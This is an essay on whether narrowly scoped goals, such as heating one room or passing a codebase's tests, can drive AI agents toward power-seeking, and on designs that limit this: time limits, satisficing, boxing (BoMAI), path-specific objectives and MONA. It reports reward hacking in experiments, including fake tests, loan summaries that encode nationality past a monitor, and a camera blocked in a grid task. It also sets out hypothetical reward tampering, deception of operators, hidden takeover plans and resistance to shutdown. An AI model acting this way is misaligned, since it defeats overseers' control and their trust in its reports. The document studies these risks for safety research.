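Real options usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all such options and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% probability.

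| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one outcome out | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To get one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that suits both agents, so we have to know something about the goal before we can predict the choice. When the goal concerns a room or a codebase, we know that much, which puts us in a better position than Tarsney's observer. The controller has reason to seek only the powers that make a warm room more likely.

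According to Tarsney, we can predict an agent's behavior much more reliably when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome it likes) or something close to it. Such power helps with nearly every goal. An agent may still have reason not to seek it if its prospects are already very good without more power, or if the downsides of seeking it are too great. In a world with many powerful competitors, where a failed attempt is dangerous, knowing that power is useful may not help us much in predicting what agents will do.

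None of this is very reassuring, because failing to show that an agent will seek power doesn't show that it won't. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about. On the other hand, one agent's gain in power isn't always another's loss. When a coding agent saves a copy of a public library, everyone else can still use the original, but the disk space and electricity it uses leave less for others.

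A local goal will often fall under Tarsney's first exception. Suppose the controller has a 99% chance of keeping the room warm without taking control of the whole building, but it could try to do so. If the attempt works, the room is certain to stay warm, and if it fails, the landlord removes the controller and the room goes cold. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 99% chance of working. But if the landlord is about to demolish the building, and the controller's chance of keeping the room warm without a takeover has dropped to 5%, the attempt needs only more than a 5% chance of working to be worthwhile.

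## How certainty and duration widen a small goal

A controller with a 99% chance of keeping its room warm has little to gain from seizing the building, but it could still raise that chance by easier means, such as adding a second thermometer, then a third. A system can put unlimited effort into a goal that is small in space, because it can always become a little surer of success. A goal that lasts a long time also calls for more effort, because dangers that hardly matter over one night become likely over thousands of years.

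### Ten paperclips and one cauldron

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an agent whose only goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Even after making them, the agent can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making them may be false. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on the book, gives a version with ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made them, trying to become more certain is always worth more to it than doing nothing. So it counts again, builds better instruments for counting, and eventually turns most available resources into infrastructure for checking.

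Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made a similar argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) about the enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. He imagined the broom running a program that estimates the expected score of each possible action and picks one with a high score. Extra buckets earn no extra points, but if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares thinks that people who set such a task want the system to "not try too hard", even when it has resources left.

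Both stories need an agent that maximises its expected score, has spare resources and loses nothing by using them. The agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser, since Soares's program only looks for the best action it can find in the time available. The third condition is easier to doubt. One commenter beneath the reading group's notes objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. The bill gives the owner a good reason to switch the machine off, but it gives the agent a reason to stop only if it affects the agent's score.

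In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. One result is that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, which supports Bostrom and Soares. But Gallow also warns against assuming that an agent will pursue everything that would be useful. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one isn't worth it because it would take a lot of time and probably fail.

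### What another check is worth

Counting paperclips doesn't make any. A check helps only if it can reveal a mistake that the agent can then fix.

Suppose the controller's thermometer has a 1% chance of a fault that would leave the room cold. Each extra thermometer has a 99% chance of exposing the fault if the others have not, and the controller can fix any fault it finds.

| Extra thermometers | Chance of a cold room | Gain from the last one added |
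|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.99 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.0099 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.000001% | 0.000099 percentage points |

Each added thermometer raises the chance of success by a hundredth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If adding thermometers has no downside, a controller that maximises its chance of success will keep adding them until the wall is full. If each one carries a penalty equivalent to losing 0.1 percentage points of that chance, the controller will add one and stop. Such a penalty can arise without anyone designing it. If drilling the hole for a thermometer has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the heater, the third one added does slightly more harm than good.

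Extra thermometers also don't reveal errors they all share, such as a fault in the controller software that reads them. An agent that suspected its own memory would have to check it against something independent, which might mean building another machine. So repeating the same easy check soon becomes pointless, but resolving the remaining doubts may take far more resources.

Checking loses its value once nothing can be corrected. Suppose a codebase's tests have to pass at 6 pm. Running them at 5:50 might reveal a failure in time to fix it. Running them again at 6:01 can only make the agent more confident about what happened at 6 pm. Bostrom's agent never reaches this point because its goal has no deadline. If it counts again in a thousand years and finds only nine paperclips, it can make another. An agent whose goal was to feel certain could gain from checking after any deadline, though it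 might find it easier to edit its own beliefs.

### A day and a million years

Suppose that every year there is a one-in-a-million chance that something will make the room cold for good. If this yearly hazard is *h* and never changes, the chance that the room stays warm for *T* years is

e^(−*hT*)

The table shows how much the controller would gain by halving the hazard.

| How long the room must stay warm | Chance of success now | Chance with half the hazard | Gain |
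|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 18 billion |
| One day | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 730 million |
| One hundred years | 99.990% | 99.995% | 1 in 20,000 |
| One million years | 37% | 61% | 24 percentage points |
| Ten million years | 0.005% | 0.67% | 0.67 percentage points |

Over a day, the gain is about one in a billion, so almost any downside or risk would outweigh it. Over a million years, the gain is worth a lot of effort, even though the target region is still the same room. Over ten million years, the gain is smaller again, but only because halving the hazard is by then far from enough.

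Making the goal bigger in space has much less effect than making it last longer. Suppose a city has a million rooms that must all stay warm for the next hour, and each has an independent one-in-a-million yearly hazard. Their combined exposure is a million hours, or about 114 years. Halving every hazard would raise the chance of complete success by about 0.006 percentage points. The same change would raise it about 4,000 times as much for a single room that must stay warm for a million years. Changing "keep this room at 21 °C for the next hour" to "keep this room at 21 °C forever" therefore changes the value of extra safety more than expanding the goal from one room to a city. The city-wide goal would still give a controller reasons to act in more places tonight.

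Ordinary hazards are much larger than one in a million, so they matter over periods far shorter than a million years. If the landlord has a 2% chance each year of ending the heating for good, the room's chance of staying warm falls to 36% after 50 years. An attempt to take over the building would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 36%, rather than only above 99%.

If the room must last literally forever, any constant hazard makes the chance of success zero, so halving the hazard once doesn't help. The controller would have to keep reducing it over time. For example, if the yearly hazard started at one in a million and the controller halved it at the end of every century, the hazards of all future years would add up to only 0.0002, and the room would have a 99.98% chance of lasting forever.

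If physics rules out keeping a room warm forever, every plan has zero chance of success and the goal gives no reason to prefer one over another. Giving the system a point for each warm year avoids this problem but still rewards unlimited effort. If the chance of failure is one in a million each year, the room stays warm for a million years on average, and each time the system halves that chance, the average doubles. Someone who asks for a warm room probably only wants it warm until they move out.

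### A target the size of a memory cell

A goal that lasts a long time can give an AI system reason to act far away, even if its target is very small. In reinforcement learning, for example, the reward is a number that a computer has to store, perhaps in a single memory cell. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent could conclude that its goal was for the reward to be sent, and would then have a reason to interfere with how it is sent.

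In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. From what the agent has seen so far, its reward could depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the paper, so from then on the agent would get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

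So far, the agent needs only some paper and perhaps some tape. It has reason to act more widely because it seeks high rewards for a long time. People who noticed the paper would remove it and shut the agent down, so a plan for permanently high reward must also stop them. The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just rewrite its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it would have to do both, because otherwise someone could shut it down the next day.

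*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. The mere possibility of tampering later could therefore give it a reason to deceive people now.

Once people were no longer a threat, the agent might start defending against comets. Cohen said the agent would reduce its chance of losing its reward over the next million years from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ if it could. But that gain is only nine in ten million, so a comet defence would be worth building only if its chance of backfiring were even smaller. Cohen also said that for an agent with a failure risk of 10⁻¹⁰, anything unprecedented, such as taking apart its own computer, starts to look like a bad idea. Near-certainty can therefore make an agent cautious, but this gives people little reassurance, because before a takeover the chance that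 they would shut down a tampering agent is much higher than one in a million.

The argument has six assumptions, and each one fails for some kinds of agent.

| Assumption | An agent for which it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at guessing where its reward comes from | One with a narrow skill that needs no such guesses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks useful information | One that somebody has designed to plan differently, as Cohen has done |
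| It doesn't start out almost sure that the reward tracks what people intended | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much the simplest explanation |
| Testing the explanations costs little | One that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available actions would let it take control of its reward | One in a sealed room that can only show text to an operator inside |
| It would beat the people trying to stop it | One no more capable than those people |

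Writing for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This is a very strong conclusion, but it rests on six assumptions that can be checked separately, so it is clear what would have to be false for it to fail. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the general idea of instrumental convergence may be too unclear to predict anything, but that objection is much weaker against these specific assumptions.

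The best-known objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. The essay covers common training methods in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. Similarly, a breeder who selects dogs for good tricks might get dogs that like doing tricks, rather than dogs that love treats and might raid the cupboard for them.

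Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays one new video game after another. To do well, it must learn what each game rewards, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubted that an agent would become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

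This reply works best for agents that must keep learning what their goal is. A coding agent that has finished training might just want working code, and tampering with the test report would not help it get that. But an agent that wants only a good report does not need a concept of reward to tamper with the report.

People are another possible counterexample. Natural selection favoured those who left more descendants, but few people make this their main goal. Cohen argued that evolution is slow and can train people only on situations that have occurred. For instance, it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could prepare an agent for them in advance. That makes evolution a poor guide to very thorough training, though perhaps a better guide to training that leaves large gaps.

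### Deadlines and a quart of milk

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Making itself more intelligent or hoarding resources first would only delay the milk. Any preparation that takes more time than it saves is irrational for this agent, however useful the results would be.

This restrains the agent only until it delivers the milk. Afterwards, it might assign some probability to having gone to the wrong house or picked up buttermilk by mistake. If it did, a late delivery would still be better than none, so checking could improve its expected score. If the first delivery was fine, the time spent checking would not lower its score. The agent could therefore have a reason to gather resources when it gets back, even if it was in too much of a hurry to gather them before its trip.

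To prevent endless checking, a goal has to be limited in time as well as in scale. With a limit such as "within the next ten minutes", the system has no reason to keep checking after that, because later corrections don't count.

Deadlines have weaknesses too. A maximiser with spare resources will still use them before time runs out, and a fast machine can do a lot in ten minutes. The system also has no reason to take into account how its actions affect anyone after the deadline, just as Arbital's broomstick has no reason to take into account what happens after 1 pm.

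A time limit also depends on how the system determines that its time is up. Cohen described an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour but might be able to break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never comes. The safe length for a task then depends on how long it takes to break a clock, which could be much less time than it takes to conquer the world. This resembles the problem with the box and the camera, because "an hour" might mean 60 minutes or the time until a timer goes off. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) raises a similar doubt about an agent whose episode ends when its operator leaves a sealed room. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever the computer has stored, which someone could alter later.

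### Settling for 99%

Another solution is to count every plan above some threshold as equally good. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* recommended this and called it satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough. If 99% is enough, a broom that is 99.9% sure its cauldron is full gains nothing by fetching more water.

The threshold helps less when it is harder to reach. With a yearly hazard of one in a million, a controller that has to keep the room warm for a day already has a chance of success far above 99%, so it can stop. If the room has to stay warm for a million years, its chance is only 37%, and reaching 99% means cutting the hazard about a hundredfold. A controller with a threshold but no deadline could therefore need almost as much of the world as a maximiser would.

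Short tasks can have the same problem. If the landlord intends to demolish the building tonight, every ordinary plan may fall below 99%, so a controller that must reach the threshold will have only extraordinary plans left. A safer controller would report that it can't reach 99% and leave the decision to someone else. A threshold also doesn't rule out destructive plans that reach it, as with Arbital's broomstick.

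### Limits on effort and knowledge

Under Arbital's definition, a task is limited in space, time and effort. Yudkowsky's rule for limited AI systems also limits the knowledge needed. For the room, the task might be to keep the air between 20.5 and 21.5 °C until 7 am, using no more than 10 kilowatt-hours and no information except the thermometer readings and tonight's forecast.

The limit on effort addresses the spare resources in Soares's argument, because once the controller has used its 10 kilowatt-hours, it can't use more to become surer of success. The limit on knowledge restricts what the controller can plan. If it has no model of the landlord, it can't plan to deceive the landlord, though it might still cause harm by accident.

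Yudkowsky applies the rule inside the system as well. A part that looks for plans should stop when it finds one or after five minutes, whichever comes first. This matters because, as Soares points out, a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximise something else, such as memory efficiency, and the modest goal may not restrain them.

Designers could instead subtract a penalty for effort from the score, as control theorists do with heaters. But an agent will accept the penalty if it gains enough in return. In the earlier example, the penalty for each thermometer equaled 0.1 percentage points of success. A controller with a 5% chance of success would buy up to 949 thermometers if together they made success certain. A fixed limit can't be outweighed in this way, although it can make the system fail at a task that needs slightly more effort than anyone expected.

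Either way, someone has to measure the effort. Cohen said it was unclear how to build a dislike of spending energy into an agent. Measuring energy use is easy for a heater on its own circuit, because a meter can record everything it uses. But a controller that pays contractors uses very little of its own electricity, and one that plugs into the neighbour's socket uses none. One commenter on the reading group's notes proposed an energy limit that would "somehow" cover all activity under the AI's control, but working out how to do that is most of the difficulty when an agent can act through other people and machines.

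### The same task every year

Many useful tasks last longer than one night. Suppose the controller earns one point for each winter in which the room stays warm, so that it has future points to lose. An extreme measure might raise this winter's chance of success by one in a million. But if the measure also has a 1% chance of provoking the landlord into removing the controller, and 50 more winters count, the controller loses up to half a point on average. The same reasoning could stop an agent with a yearly paperclip quota from seizing the Earth's resources to recount this year's output. People might resist, and if they had even a small chance of succeeding, the expected loss of next year's paperclips could outweigh the benefit of the recount.

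But the later winters also give the controller a reason to remove lasting threats. Suppose again that the landlord has a 2% chance each year of ending the heating for good. The controller could try to take over the building now, with a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, every winter will be warm, but if it fails, the landlord will remove it and none will be.

| Winters that count | Expected warm winters without an attempt | Expected warm winters with an attempt |
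|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 49.0 | 500 |

The controller does better by leaving the landlord alone if fewer than 78 winters count toward its goal, and by trying to take over if 78 or more do. So a yearly goal can keep an agent from taking measures that help only this year, but if enough years count, their combined benefit gives the agent reason to try to take over.

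Designers could avoid this by making the controller choose its actions each year for that year's score alone. It would then have no reason to protect later winters or to avoid spoiling them. In October, provoking the landlord could still ruin its score for the whole winter. By the last night of March, its actions could barely raise or lower that score.

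## Designs that close the path to the outside world

A controller that counts only this winter's score can still lose it by provoking the landlord in October, because the landlord has until March to respond. This couldn't happen if nothing the controller did outside could affect its score before the winter ended. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design based on this idea, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI.

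### Reward first, door second

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. It can only print text on a screen. At each step, the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode, ignoring all later ones.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. The episode then ends before the door opens, and the machine gets zero reward for each remaining step. The machine can't affect anything outside until the operator walks out, and by then it has received all its reward for the episode, so taking over the power grid, or the world, wouldn't increase that reward.

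The room has to be extremely well sealed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* proposes putting the operator in a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the installation wipes the computer's memory and blows itself up with the operator inside. According to the paper, the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining.

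The machine learns partly from a human mentor, who is not the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses all the actions, which is more likely when the machine expects to learn more from the mentor. In the others, the machine plans using whichever model of the world currently seems most probable. Cohen and colleagues proved five theorems about this arrangement.

| Theorem | What it establishes |
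|---|---|
| 1 | The probability of calling the mentor falls to zero, fast enough that its squares have a finite expected sum |
| 2 and 3 | The machine's predictions become accurate, both for the mentor's way of acting and for its own |
| 4 | In the long run, the machine expects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would get |
| 5 | Given a harsh enough penalty on memory, the machine will almost certainly settle on models in which its effects on the outside can't raise its reward |

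For example, Theorem 1 allows the probability of calling the mentor to be 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The mentor would then take about seven or eight of the first thousand episodes.

The first four theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities the machine considers. To meet this assumption, the machine has to simulate the entire world along with a great many false alternatives. BoMAI's inventors acknowledge that nobody could run it, but they hope that someone will later transfer its safety features to a practical system.

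### What the machine believes about the door

Cohen and colleagues call a machine in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that it has nothing to gain by acting on the outside world. But the machine acts on its beliefs, so it might still try if it wrongly believed that it could gain something there.

A machine that predicts well might still believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, instead of the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all of the machine's experience equally well. A machine with the first belief could try to trick the operator into starting something after the episode that would change the stored number.

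Cohen and colleagues take this as a general warning that a causal diagram with all the right properties doesn't guarantee that the agent it describes will behave well. Their diagram of the room has no path from the machine's actions, through the outside world, to a reward that counts, so by the control incentive criterion the machine has nothing to gain outside. But the diagram describes the real room, and the machine plans with its own model, which may contain such a path.

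Their solution is to make models of the wrong kind less probable from the start. While predicting what happens in an episode, a model can use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ. Its initial probability is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. Between episodes its memory is unlimited. A model can therefore save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, then working out everything that happened there once the episode is over. A model in which the reward depends on later tampering can't do this, because it has to predict during the episode how the outside world will respond. If that takes 20 extra cells, the model starts out about a million times less probable with β = 0.5, and 10⁴⁰ times less probable with β = 0.01.

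Theorem 5 also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the wrong kind uses more memory than the true one. This seems reasonable, since modelling the room and the outside should take more memory than modelling the room alone. The assumption could fail if some model that included the outside happened to describe the room more compactly.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a public leaderboard for simple simulated control tasks. Successful programs generally used larger neural networks for larger tasks. The widest layer had 20 units for one task with two state variables, but 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24. The last two tasks were the same size, so some of the difference probably comes from difficulty. The researchers present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

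The theorem also covers only the long run and does not specify how many episodes it takes for the machine to become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the machine will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there. This is plausible for a machine that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a language model, which has read about the outside world before its first episode.

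### Smoke in the sealed room

Events outside the box can still change the machine's reward, but the box prevents the machine from influencing those events to increase its reward. If a power cut stops the machine at step 60 of a 100-step episode, it loses up to 40 points of reward. It still has no reason to act on the power line, because nothing it does can reach the line before the episode ends.

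The machine also has no reason to prepare for the next power cut. On Monday it could easily persuade the operator to have a battery installed that night, but the battery would protect only Tuesday's reward. The company that owns the room therefore has to protect it. It can still strengthen the power line or complain to the electricity supplier, but now people decide which distant actions are worth taking.

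Threats that the machine can influence from inside are more worrying. If the operator smells smoke at step 60 and presses the button, the machine gets nothing for the last 40 steps, so it has a reason to say the smoke is harmless. Giving it an average reward for the missing steps would reduce this incentive, but a machine that was doing badly would then have a reason to frighten the operator out of the room.

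Cohen and colleagues discuss the related danger that the machine could blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside. They reply that the machine can act outside only through the operator, who could make any such threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This seems right if the operator knows which later actions the machine has influenced, but an operator who goes home with a useful-looking computer program may not know this.

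The design also gives up a lot of usefulness. A boxed machine could write a heating plan for the room in this report, but it would get its reward before anyone knew whether the plan had kept the room warm. Its reward therefore depends on convincing the operator, and the plans that do so may not be the ones that work. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could test a proposal between episodes, learn from its failures, and then ask for the best argument against the next one.

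The codebase suits this design better. Engineers could put copies of the code, the tests and every library on a sealed server. The agent would write a change, the tests would run, and the agent would get its score before anyone used the change elsewhere. It would have no reason to contact the volunteers who maintain the libraries, but it also couldn't install a library that nobody had thought to copy, or find out that a bank had changed its payment system. The agent would be indifferent to what its code did after leaving the server, so people would still have to check the code for harmful effects.

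### Leaving the landlord out of the calculation

A sealed room cuts off the whole outside world. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a more selective method. It lets an agent act in the world but removes the benefit of influencing parts of it that the designers choose.

They call a part of the world delicate if it's hard to say what state it should be in and easy for someone to manipulate it for the worse. A person's political beliefs are an example. The landlord's wishes are another, since nobody wants to write a formula for what the landlord ought to want. In the room, the controller's command can affect the score in two ways:

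command → heater → air temperature → score

command ⇢ landlord → air temperature → score

The dashed arrow is the effect that the designers want the controller to leave out of its calculations. An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that gives the highest expected score, counting all its effects. With a path-specific objective, the agent instead maximises

E[U(*a*, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is what the delicate part of the world would have done if the agent had taken some default action ā, such as sending the landlord nothing. The agent still compares different actions, but it calculates every score as if the landlord had seen only the default.

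Suppose the landlord has a 2% chance of switching off the heating circuit this winter, and nothing else threatens the room. A false warning about frozen pipes would reduce that chance to zero. A spare heater on another circuit would keep the room warm in half the cases where the landlord switched off the first circuit. The table gives the chance of a warm room as the controller would calculate it.

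| Action | Counting all effects | Assuming the landlord got no message | Assuming the landlord never changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Send the false warning | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Install the spare heater | 99% | 99% | 100% |

An ordinary controller sends the warning. The path-specific controller in the middle column installs the spare heater, which is what we want. The last column shows a simpler version that Farquhar and colleagues also consider, in which the agent assumes that the delicate part of the world stays as it is. This removes the reason to deceive the landlord, but also the reason to prepare for what the landlord might do. For a system that has to cope with outside threats, a realistic forecast of the landlord's behaviour is therefore much better than the assumption that the landlord stays the same.

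In one experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the shortcut. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the shortcut whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way.

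If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, however, the path-specific agent takes the shortcut. The researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the shortcut. They count this flexibility as an advantage. It also shows how little the method requires of the agent, which never uses the person as a means but has no reason to help the person out of the water.

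Their other experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in any topic they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences with hardly any loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change people doesn't help much if ordinary use of the system changes them.

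Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require, for safety, that the delicate part of the world be stable, meaning hard to damage without trying to. The landlord may not meet this condition. Suppose running the heater at full power all day makes the room slightly safer but keeps tripping the building's fuses, and the landlord would respond by removing the controller. An ordinary controller would take the risk of removal into account, but one that calculates as if the landlord had noticed nothing would ignore that risk and trip the fuses. So ignoring a path can remove a selfish reason to behave well along with the selfish reason to manipulate.

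The method also needs a good simulation. When effects develop over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate what an action did through the heater from what it did through the landlord, so designers must add assumptions about how the world works. They also have to decide what is delicate. Fixing the landlord's behaviour in the calculation blocks every route through the landlord, including indirect ones such as a letter to the landlord's sister, but it doesn't protect the grid operator or the town council unless someone lists them too.

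### Planning only as far as an overseer can follow

Most plans that involve acting far away need preparation. The controller might befriend the landlord in October so that a request succeeds in January. Under MONA, the training method described earlier, the controller would learn to befriend the landlord only if the overseer who rates its actions thought doing so was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the programming task, ordinary training led to blatant cheating after about 500 training steps. When asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Each method had ten training runs.

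In the second setting, a language model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject the applicant from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was

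0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made almost no difference.

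The third setting comes closest to a local goal that gives an agent reason to act beyond its target. On a small grid, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push in both. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more time, agents could plan farther ahead without learning to block it, which is consistent with the earlier rule about horizons.

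*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two kinds of training on this grid. These are still toy problems. The language model tasks had only two steps each, while a coding agent may take hundreds.

The overseer's rating must not depend on what happens after the action, because a rating based on real results brings back the incentive to influence those results by any available means. In a version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the rating on the decision that a second, unchanging model made from the summary. The model writing the summaries soon learned to slant them so that the second model used nationality without being told it.

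MONA also can't prevent harm that takes a single step. One command can run a script that emails ten thousand people, and MONA treats this as one action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage, but they acknowledge that nobody knows that size for very capable systems.

How much usefulness a system loses under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a perfect overseer leads to the best possible behaviour, and that if the ratings correctly measure how well an expert would do from each point onward, the system does at least as well as the expert. But real overseers sometimes fail to recognize good actions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played its now-famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked. An overseer would probably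 have rated the move badly, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

### A Go board and a circuit board

Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 was trustworthy because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. Another safety advantage is that AlphaGo looked for good moves by working through possible games, in which the rules alone determined what happened next and who won. No sequence of legal moves in those games could affect anything outside them, so even a much more powerful search could only return a point on the board.

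This suggests limiting what a system thinks about as well as what it wants. Under domaining, one of Yudkowsky's principles for limited AI systems, a system learns only what it needs for its task and keeps separate subjects separate. For example, it shouldn't use its knowledge of its operators while designing a machine part. This goes further than limiting the system's total knowledge, because the system may know about people for one purpose and still be unable to use that knowledge for another.

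Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued more broadly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development could produce a large collection of services, such as translation or circuit design. Each service would deliver a bounded result using bounded resources and time, and could greatly outperform people at its task without being an agent that pursues goals in the wider world. Drexler thought these services could together do everything people want from a single general agent.

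Somebody still has to connect the services. Suppose one service forecasts power cuts, another writes persuasive letters and a third makes payments. If a fourth directs the other three to keep a room at 21 °C, the combination has much the same reach as the capable controller in this report, even though no single service has that reach. Drexler's approach limits distant action only if people keep control of the connections, and developers have a strong commercial reason to automate the connections too.

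A formal domain also limits a system only while the system's scores come from inside that domain. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed electronic circuits. It tried many arrangements of real transistors, kept those with the best output, varied them and repeated the process. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Some of the winning circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal of their own.

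This goal was very local, since it concerned the voltage at one point on a board. Neither the circuits nor the algorithm had any model of the laboratory. But the algorithm scored each circuit by measuring a real voltage, so anything that affected it could help a circuit win, including equipment the researchers hadn't thought of as part of the experiment. If the researchers had scored the circuits in a simulation without radio waves, no circuit could have won this way.

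The circuits show that a search can use the outside world without representing it. They used the nearby computers without changing them, so they aren't an example of a system extending its influence. But they do show how a local goal can come to depend on something outside the system, because such a circuit would fail if somebody switched the computers off. A more capable system in the same position would have a reason to keep them on.

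The codebase lies between these two cases. If the agent must prove mathematically that its program meets a specification, its problem is much like Go. If the program must pass tests on a live server, the result can depend on the clock, the network or a file that another team left behind. A search through thousands of programs may find one that passes only because of that file. Running the tests on a clean machine each time removes most of these influences, but only those that someone anticipated.

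Solving a simulated problem introduces errors of its own. A controller that plans a room's heating in a simulation may find a schedule that works only because the simulation models the walls incorrectly. The real room then goes cold, but this mistake gives the controller no reason to interfere with the power grid.

### How much a controller needs to know

A system that has no information about the outside world may fail to protect its target. How serious this is depends on what kind of information it lacks.

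| What the controller knows about | Threat this helps it handle | Distant action this helps it plan |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Open windows and cold fronts | None |
| Mains voltage | Power cuts, while the battery lasts | None |
| Tonight's forecast | A very cold night, by heating the room early | None |
| How the landlord reacts to messages | The landlord's plan to switch off the heating | Deceiving or pressuring the landlord |

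The knowledge in the first three rows is about what reaches the room, and it helps the controller defend the room without suggesting anything to do elsewhere. Only the knowledge in the last row, which is about other people, both helps it defend the room and suggests actions elsewhere. The owners lose little if the controller lacks this knowledge, because the landlord is usually entitled to switch off the heating. Knowledge of other people is most useful to the controller when those people may not want it to succeed.

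Attackers are harder to deal with in this way. A coding agent can wait seven days before installing a new library without knowing anything about who might have tampered with it. But to find the xz backdoor, someone had to investigate software from outside the codebase, which an agent that knew nothing about attackers couldn't have done.

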